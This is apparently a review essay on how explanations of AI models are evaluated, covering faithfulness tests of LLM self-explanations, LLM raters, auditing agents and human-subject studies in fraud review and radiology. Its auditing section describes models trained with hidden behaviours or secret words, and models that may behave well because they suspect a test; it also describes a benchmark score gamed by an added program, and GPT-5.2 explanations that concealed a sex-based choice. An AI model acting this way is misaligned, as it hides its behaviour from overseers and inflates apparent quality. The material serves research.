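The most favourable recent evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its judgement on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and most cases came from real datasets. Questions invented by language models can combine details that make no sense together, and using real cases avoids this.

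To allow for differences in the baseline, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Perfect prediction was not always possible, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, even predicting the model's most likely answer to every question would have given a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with 36% using the explanations.

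Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. It seems at least as important that the borrowed explanations kept about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply by justifying the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues looked for self-knowledge by training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. A model trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

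The averages also include serious failures: between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. Most people who read the explanation would presumably have made the same wrong prediction as the five models, but the study did not test human readers.

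### Asking a language model to rate explanations

A language model can also give its opinion of an explanation in place of a human user. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared such opinions with people's. The study used a system that recommends films by following links between films, genres and people. For each of 989 recommendations, a language model wrote 18 explanations, each from a prompt with different information. Fourteen language models rated all the explanations on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation". 216 people rated 100 of the explanations, which came from five of the 18 prompts.

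People and language models both gave the lowest average ratings to the shortest explanations, which came from a prompt containing only the path of links behind the recommendation. Average ratings for the other four prompts were close, ranging from 3.49 to 3.63 out of 5 among people and from 3.47 to 3.58 among the models, and the two groups ranked these prompts differently. The models could therefore identify the least popular kind of explanation, but the study provides little reason to trust their choice among the rest.

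Language models agreed only modestly with people on individual explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the human results, with an alpha of 0.45. Agreement was limited partly because people disagreed with one another. Alpha was between 0.04 and 0.11 among people who had rated explanations from the same prompt. The models' ratings were significantly less spread out than people's, so replacing people with a panel of models would understate how differently readers react.

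How closely the language models' ratings matched people's also depended on the statement. People gave their highest average rating, 3.78, to "The explanation would help me to identify when the recommendations are wrong", but the models' average was below 3. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend testing each statement with people before relying on models to rate it. They also recommend using models with at least 120 billion parameters, because larger models tended to agree better with people.

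Like people, the language models gave higher ratings to longer and harder texts. Both also preferred explanations that could not have been factual, because the prompt lacked the information needed to write a true one. People's favourites came from a prompt that contained nothing about the viewer's history or how the system had chosen the film, so the writing model made up the viewer's tastes. The participants were judging recommendations meant for someone else, and might have spotted inventions about themselves more easily. But a language model that shares a human weakness can predict people's approval well and still miss a false explanation, so Wardatzky and colleagues want the facts checked separately.

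On this evidence, ratings by language models are good enough to help choose which explanations to show people. They could replace some human ratings only if researchers measured and corrected for the difference between model and human ratings.

### Simulated decisions

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high quality ratings indicate that an explanation will be useful. It used explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned numerical attributions into short texts, using a method whose output had scored well for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as readers, giving 2,730 judgements across five experiments.

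| Task for the reader | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 0.417 | 0.392 |
| The same task, with a text about another week as a placebo | 0.450 | 0.479 (placebo 0.458) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when its inputs change | 0.533 | 0.579 |
| Learn from five explained examples, then estimate the error on a new one | 0.364 | 0.405 |
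| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 0.300 | 0.150 |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The study is too small to show that the texts had no effect, and its estimates are compatible with either a moderate benefit or some harm.

With the texts, the readers recognised half as many of the corrupted forecasts and accepted slightly more of the normal ones, up from 95% to 98%. This suggests that the texts made them more willing to call any forecast reliable. Lukassen and colleagues had corrupted the inputs so that they were wrong for the season, but the texts described the resulting attributions as if they made sense.

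They also argue that having a text raises confidence, whatever the text contains. In the placebo experiment, average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. The rise with the placebo narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and confidence did not rise in every experiment. This evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the evidence about corrupted inputs.

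Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that no people took part in any of the five experiments. They think the harm could be larger with human readers, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. The benefit could also be larger, though. When the experimenters tested the effect of the text, the simulated readers always had the table of numerical attributions too, and a language model can read such a table without help. The texts are meant for people who can't, so testing them on a language model is a poor way to find out whether they are useful.

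### When the reader is a machine

Sometimes the intended user of an explanation is a language model. An auditing agent, for example, is a language model that investigates another model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, and it can use interpretability tools. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps such an agent by giving it the explanation and measuring the result. This provides direct evidence about the real user, as a trial with doctors does for a diagnostic aid. However, the evidence applies only to the agent tested, and if the agent reports to a person, it does not show whether that person understands the report.

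Language model agents can also fail to benefit from good information. *AuditBench* (2026) tests agents on models trained to have hidden behaviours, and finds that agents can miss behaviours their tools are able to reveal. One tool, which makes the audited model continue a piece of text, reliably exposed certain behaviours when a program automatically gave it varied inputs. When agents had to use the tool on their own, they never called it in two-thirds of runs and found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Other tools distracted the agents. Agents given transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, relied on them too much and missed behaviours that agents without the transcripts would normally have found.

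Karvonen and colleagues tested behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, finds surprising responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to see what caused them. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names had apparently caused the error, because it appeared only once in 30 attempts after CHIVE renamed two of them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

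They turned these experiments into a prediction test. An agent sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by 15 or less. Karvonen and colleagues left out anything in between. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also call one of three tools up to five times:

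- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in free text;
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features with their descriptions.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the models under investigation, whether the agents were built on Claude, GPT or Gemini models. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions still did not improve. The tools did affect the agents' answers, sometimes leading them to the right one but misleading them about as often.

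The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but hardly ever connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools have helped agents in earlier tests with planted behaviours, perhaps because the agents only had to notice something out of place. For example, if researchers train a model to hide a secret word, the word can show up in its internal activity without appearing anywhere in the conversation. In natural cases, the cause is usually part of the prompt and nothing looks unusual. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the negative result and treats making such tools useful to agents as an open problem.

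The agents in this experiment do read the tools' output, but their task is still a proxy for the questions developers want answered. Anyone who can run the model could find the answer by making the edit and observing the result, which is why the agents were not allowed to intervene on the model. Developers want these tools for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for the harder ones. Their argument is reasonable if both kinds of question depend on similar information inside the model, which nobody has established.

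A tool might also be useful for suggesting explanations an agent would not have thought of, even if the tool can't identify the right one. Karvonen and colleagues checked this in four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

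## Experiments with people

People can skim or ignore an explanation, and only a study with people can measure how often they do and how much it matters. Researchers use several measures in these studies, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### The main measures

| Measure | What the participant does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation gain | Predicts the model's output on new inputs | Accuracy with explanations − accuracy without |
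| Error localisation | Looks for the faulty step in a piece of reasoning | Errors placed at the right step ÷ faulty traces |
| False alarms | The same task | Correct traces called faulty ÷ correct traces |
| Decision accuracy | Makes a decision with the model's help | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions |
| Overreliance | The same task | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs |
| Satisfaction | Rates statements about the explanation | Average rating, usually out of five or seven |

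Satisfaction is the only one of these with no answer key.

The same decisions can produce several scores that give different impressions. Suppose a participant sees 20 answers from an AI, 12 right and 8 wrong, and accepts 9 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones.

- Her decision accuracy is (9 + 2) ÷ 20 = 55%.
- Her overreliance is 6 ÷ 8 = 75%.
- Of the 15 answers she accepted, 6 were wrong, or 40%.

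She accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so she can't tell them apart. The 40% figure doesn't show this because it depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the figure would fall to 10% even if her judgement stayed the same. One study covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) therefore counts how many right and wrong outputs people accept and how many they reject. Readers can calculate any of the rates from those four counts.

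*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance more broadly, to also include delegating a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate. This is harder to score because someone has to decide when delegation is appropriate.

### Finding planted errors

Many language models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and users may read it to check the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for this text. One gave little more than the answer, and another was a plain series of steps. The other four were:

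- the majority answer from several attempts, with one of those attempts and the level of agreement;
- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller subproblems;
- a general template applied to the problem.

GPT-5 produced all the traces. Lim and her co-authors kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, so that the formats would not differ in correctness. They planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces and checked each by hand. Fifty people recruited from university classes each looked for errors in all six formats of a single problem. Only some of those traces contained errors.

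| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located | Willingness to rely on it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

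Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats, while plain steps are better for finding errors. The evidence is good that plain steps are better than planned solutions for this purpose. Participants located nearly all the errors in plain steps but little more than half of those in planned solutions, a gap too large to attribute easily to chance. However, they located errors almost as well with subproblems as with plain steps.

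The false-alarm rates are much less certain. No format had more than 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty traces. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% match 2 in 26 and 5 in 24, so the difference between plain steps and subproblems may be only three answers. The formats were also tested on different material, since only the subproblem and template formats had planted errors on factual questions.

The preference for planned solutions over plain steps was also slight, at 13 people to 11. When asked which format gave them the most confidence in a decision, however, 16 people chose the planned format, 15 chose subproblems and only 4 chose plain steps. Yet the same people had rated plain steps highest for reliance when they judged each format separately. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what users trust depending on when they asked.

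### Accepting right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who mostly could not check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

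They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
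| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their results don't support this for traces. People who saw the trace accepted many more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. False trust was highest with no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without one.

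Participants accepted wrong answers about four percentage points more often when shown one-sided arguments, and about seven points less often when shown two-sided arguments. But with roughly 100 wrong answers per group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points, and more if some participants were generally more trusting than others. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

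Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered. R1 produced the traces on the way to its answer, though they may not describe its computation accurately either. Ratings of how well an explanation reveals the AI's reasoning therefore seem to measure something closer to readability.

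### Satisfaction with empty explanations

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but tells the reader nothing new. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with informative ones, which they call actionable. Their 189 participants had to choose the age at which people in invented cases should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes.

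Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age to file after each one. A third of them received no explanation. Another third received placebic text, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The rest received a reason they could apply to other cases, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

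The average error on the test was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebic ones. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.0025), but the difference between actionable explanations and none was not (p = 0.073). Participants also earned a bonus that shrank with each year of error and reached zero at four years. The actionable group earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups.

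The two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI. Shymanski and colleagues tested for equivalence and found that any difference was probably smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale. This is better evidence of similar satisfaction than a non-significant difference would be, though the result only just passed the test (p = 0.048).

The result depends on how satisfaction is measured. Two of the three statements that participants rated were about enjoying the AI or working with it, which people can do without learning anything. Participants also rated separate statements about whether the explanations had given helpful insight. Those data were inconclusive, showing neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Participants who did better on the test gave higher insight ratings (a correlation of 0.32), so these ratings were somewhat informative about learning.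 A developer who asked only whether users liked the AI would still have had no reason to choose the explanations that worked.

People can also rely on an AI more than their stated attitudes suggest. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of an AI's advice but relied on it anyway.

### From proxy tasks to decisions

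Human studies also range from simplified tasks to real work, and results can differ between them. Buçinca and colleagues ran their experiments on the fat content of meals partly to test this. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. The AI was simulated and made mistakes on a quarter of the meals.

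In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. They were 64% accurate whether the explanations used photographs or ingredient lists, but 58% trusted the AI with the photographs more and 62% preferred it. Another 102 people took part in the decision task, and 65 of them saw explanations along with the AI's recommendations. Most of this group favored the AI with the ingredient lists instead, with 65% trusting it more and 63% preferring it.

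Their performance did not match their preference. When the AI was right, people were about equally accurate with photographs (78%) and ingredient lists (81%). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 63% with photographs and 48% with lists. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, and the ratings from the decision task favored the lists.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. Participants had found the ingredient lists more demanding in the proxy task. When people could skip that effort, a list that looked thorough may have encouraged them to accept the recommendation. A small follow-up, in which 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, gives some support. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud probably made them engage with the explanations. If so, this standard method for observing users can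 change how they respond.

The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Still, this is one comparison between two kinds of explanation, so it shows that a proxy task can mislead but not how often. Overall, people decided correctly 74% of the time with explanations and 68% of the time with the AI's recommendation alone.

### Fraud analysts

A study can be unrealistic even when it uses the right people and a real task. Two experiments on card fraud tested the same three professional analysts with the same model and explanation methods but reached different conclusions.

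In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied a model that scores an online retailer's transactions for risk of fraud. The retailer automatically approves low-risk transactions and declines high-risk ones, while analysts review the uncertain cases. The researchers gave the analysts information in three stages: first the transaction alone, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six features that had most influenced the score. The explanations came from three attribution methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter.

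Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, objected that the first experiment differed from the analysts' real work. Half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review. The analysts could only approve or decline transactions, but at work they can also pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The main score was accuracy, which treats every mistake as equally costly.

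The second experiment corrected all three. Its main score, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the researchers' estimates of the costs, it becomes

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate sales blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

Blocking a legitimate sale costs 0.8 times its value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). The customer has a 50% chance of not completing the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, and the researchers value the lost future business at three times the sale. The denominator counts each sale plus that future business. Approving a fraudulent sale costs more because the retailer loses the goods, pays a fee and may attract more fraud.

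Suppose an analyst reviews 100 transactions of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. If she approves everything, her accuracy is 85% and her regret is 4,500 ÷ 34,000, or 13%. If she catches 10 of the frauds but also blocks 20 legitimate sales, her accuracy falls to 75%, but her regret improves to 3,100 ÷ 34,000, or 9%. Ranking the two policies by accuracy would therefore favor the one that is worse for the retailer.

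| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Regret, second study | Average time, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| With the model's score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s |
| With score and random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
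| With score and irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the first study, the model's score seemed to make the analysts perform worse, and the explanations seemed to partly reverse this. Jesus and colleagues reported that the partial reversal was not statistically significant, so the evidence for the explanations was already weak. In the second study, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but the explanations did not detectably improve accuracy or regret, and two of the three explanation methods made the analysts significantly slower.

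Much of the time the score saved came from fewer referrals to senior colleagues, which fell from 5.9% of cases to 2.2%. The researchers counted each referral as ten minutes, so this drop would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case.

We can't tell which change to the design made the difference, because Amarasinghe and colleagues made them all at once. The fraud rate is a likely candidate. Analysts who expect most transactions to be legitimate will miss many frauds in a sample where half are fraudulent. In the first study, analysts caught only between a quarter and just over a third of the frauds.

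The random and irrelevant features are one of the main strengths of the second design. An irrelevant explanation might cite the last two digits of the customer's internet address. The analysts clearly noticed a problem, since they rated the information much poorer and felt less confident than with real explanations, but their decisions were about as good. Real explanations made them more confident than the score alone did, but didn't change how often they referred a case to someone else.

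Both experiments have serious weaknesses. Three people made all the decisions, so the results may reflect their habits. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, in which TreeSHAP was the first explanation method and the random and irrelevant features came last. Some of the delay with TreeSHAP may have come from its novelty, since the analysts seem to have learned to ignore explanations as the study went on.

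*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a related experiment that used a simplified version of matching research papers to reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's score, though most thought the highlights were helpful. Highlights designed for the task led to better decisions than either. They marked passages that the paper and the reviewer's profile had in common, and did not try to explain the model.

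### Doctors

Results in medicine are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation (p = 0.013). But only 34 of the dermatologists improved with the explanation, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

One of the largest recent experiments is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from written descriptions and scans.

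Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given an unexplained diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 correct cases compared with 15. An analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the step-by-step format. Another, limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, found no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues note that this second analysis excludes the cases where the advice was most likely to matter.

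They attribute the benefit to doctors being better able to spot GPT-4's mistakes, but the figures for overreliance don't fit this very well. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, no less often than with an unexplained diagnosis. When it was right, they agreed with it more often if they saw the reasoning. The students in the false-trust study behaved the same way with reasoning traces. In both studies, the reasoning seems to have made people more willing to accept good answers without making them better at rejecting bad ones.

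Lists of possible diagnoses were worse. Radiologists followed the first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list of five looked complete and discouraged the radiologists from considering a sixth. The comparison is imperfect because the patients GPT-4 misdiagnosed varied by format. Radiologists rated all the formats as about equally helpful.

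In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had 10 clinicians, and they rated 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Of the 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, 25 reported a positive effect. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found no effect or a mixed one.

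Many studies also compare doctors who see an AI's prediction and an explanation of it with doctors who have no AI, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. One study in the review avoided this by testing 35 neurosurgeons in three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant.

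### Where human studies go wrong

As with the random highlights on hotel reviews, better performance is not evidence that the explanations are faithful, even when they beat a placebo. In the pension study, researchers wrote the actionable explanations themselves. Participants learned from them because they were true about pensions, and would have learned just as much if the calculator behind the answers had worked differently.

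Studies with few participants can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. A study of ten clinicians will usually miss an improvement of two or three percentage points, which could still matter across thousands of patients. If it does find a significant effect, the estimate is likely to be too large, because only an exaggerated estimate could have reached significance. Collecting more decisions from the same few people helps less than it seems to. The second fraud study had 500 transactions in each condition, but these don't provide as much evidence as decisions from 500 independent analysts would.

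Prior knowledge can make an explanation unnecessary. In the false-trust study, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged the bare answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve it. If many participants already know the answers, a useful explanation will appear to have no effect. Differences in knowledge between groups can also distort the apparent effect of an explanation. Palod and colleagues asked about familiarity before each problem, which lets researchers separate the results by prior knowledge, though the groups then become very small.

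Results from one group of users often fail to transfer to another. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diseases in which explanations made lay participants more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. These findings are compatible because novices can gain more from good advice and be harmed more by bad advice. But a hospital can't learn from a study with students which effect will dominate among its staff.

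The setting of an experiment also matters. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations during live clinical work. The study gave 45 emergency physicians an accurate AI with heatmaps, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

Another problem with online studies is that participants can now ask a chatbot for the answers. Palod and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes people did not use outside tools. Paying for each correct judgement encourages participants to concentrate, but it also rewards anyone who pastes the problem into a chatbot. Common attention checks offer little protection. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who failed questions such as "What color is the sky?", which catches careless participants but would not catch someone using a chatbot.

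Asking participants directly is only a partial solution, because it depends on their honesty. Some of the radiologists working without AI told Spitzer and colleagues that they had used the internet, but none reported using a language model, which is mildly reassuring.

If participants secretly use chatbots, the measured differences between explanations will tend to shrink, because participants will be relying on the chatbot's judgement instead of what they read. Their answers could also look more like those of language models used as stand-ins for people, which would make the models seem better substitutes than they are. Supervised sessions would largely prevent this, but they cost more and usually have fewer participants.

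## Comparisons of automated scores with human results

If automated scores could predict how much an explanation helps people, developers could skip most human studies. Several teams have tested this by evaluating the same explanations both ways, and most found weak or inconsistent agreement. But they compared explanations from existing methods, which differed in more than faithfulness, so they couldn't isolate its effect. Baer and colleagues addressed this by deliberately making some explanations less faithful.

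### The first comparisons

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, had both people and a model tell happy faces from angry ones in photographs with some of the pixels hidden. An attribution method chose which pixels stayed visible, starting with the top 5% and ending with the top 60%. If the method picks out informative pixels, people and the model should both recognise the emotion when few pixels are visible.

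The 62 participants did best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients, and the difference was largest when they could see about 15% of the pixels. The model's results gave no stable ranking of the methods, and in some cases it was most accurate with plain gradients. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) had already reported the same pattern.

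This doesn't make guided backpropagation the best explanation. Its heatmaps mostly trace edges, which probably makes a face easier to recognise from a few pixels. They also barely changed when researchers scrambled the model's weights. The participants were reading faces, so a method could help them without revealing anything about the model.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap. The researchers correlated participants' accuracy with three automated scores of how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box around the object, for each of two attribution methods and two sets of photographs. The highest of the 12 correlations was 0.22, so that score accounted for about 5% of the variation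 in accuracy. Nine of the 12 were between −0.12 and 0.07.

People often answered correctly when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the photograph. The choice of heatmap also made little difference. On a mix of ordinary photographs and ones altered to fool the classifier, accuracy was 72.6% and 73.9% with the two attribution methods, 72.1% with a heatmap that marked the most eye-catching object and ignored the classifier, and 72.4% with no heatmap. Showing three similar photographs from the training data raised accuracy to 76.1%, so a more useful explanation could improve performance on this task. But accuracy was nearly the same with good and bad heatmaps, which left very little variation that a heatmap score could predict.

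The correlations also came only from photographs with correct labels, so in effect they measured whether the scores predicted how readily people accepted a correct label.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, came closer to testing understanding. They recruited 1,150 people, and their main analyses used the 723 who passed the checks. Participants studied a classifier's outputs on 15 images, in three batches of five, and after each batch they predicted its outputs on new images. Six groups studied heatmaps from different attribution methods, one group had no explanations, and one had a control map that ignored the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so the heatmaps couldn't give away the answers. The score for each method was

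utility = accuracy after studying with explanations ÷ accuracy after studying without them

averaged over the three tests. Values above 1 mean that the explanations helped.

The results varied between classifiers. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. The heatmap method Grad-CAM helped most here, with an average accuracy of 82% compared with 62% without explanations, for a utility of 1.34. For a classifier that sorted leaves from two plant families, the best utility was 1.13. For one that often confused two species of fox, no method beat the group without explanations. The control map had utilities of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 for the three classifiers, so studying a heatmap was not enough by itself to improve accuracy much.

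Colin and colleagues then scored the methods' faithfulness with a deletion test. They found no positive relationship between these scores and utility, and possibly a slight negative one, since some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. They warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to come at the expense of usefulness.

The data are too thin to support that warning. Each classifier had only six attribution methods, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual threshold for significance. The methods also differed in ways other than faithfulness. For the huskies and wolves, simpler heatmaps tended to be more useful. For the foxes, the highlighted regions looked much the same in both species, and a heatmap that marks the ears can't show which feature of the ears matters.

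### Goodhart's law

Scores for written explanations don't track human opinion much better. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied systems that answer questions and select sentences from Wikipedia as supporting facts. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by how well their answers and supporting facts match the ones human annotators chose. Schuff and colleagues took ten systems from the leaderboard and added five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random facts. Seventy-five people each rated 25 answers from a single system. Their ratings covered, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct.

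Most correlations between the automated scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues review two earlier studies of other kinds of written explanation, in which the best automated scores reached average correlations of only 0.29 and 0.39. In the second study, two human ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.82, so careless rating is unlikely to fully explain the low figures.

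Schuff and colleagues also suspected that the leaderboard's score had become less informative over time. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A score for supporting facts may track quality at first, because systems can score well only by finding the right facts. Once developers compete on the score, they also find changes that raise it without helping readers, so high-scoring systems are no longer reliably better.

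To test this, they calculated the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the human ratings for systems submitted within the same 12 months, then moved this window forward. The correlations fell from moderate and positive to low, and some became negative. This fits Goodhart's law, but there were only ten real systems, so each window can contain only a few, and only five people rated each system. The correlation could also have fallen because later systems were all fairly good and so hard to tell apart.

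*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that a score can rise while explanations stay the same. To raise the comprehensiveness scores of a film-review classifier, the researchers added a second program trained to recognise reviews with missing words. Intact reviews went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations didn't change. For reviews with missing words, the added program returned whatever probability gave the best score.

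Suppose the classifier gives an intact review a probability of 0.7, and 0.4 when the top-ranked words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. If the added program returns 0 instead of 0.4, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, although the explanation highlights the same words.

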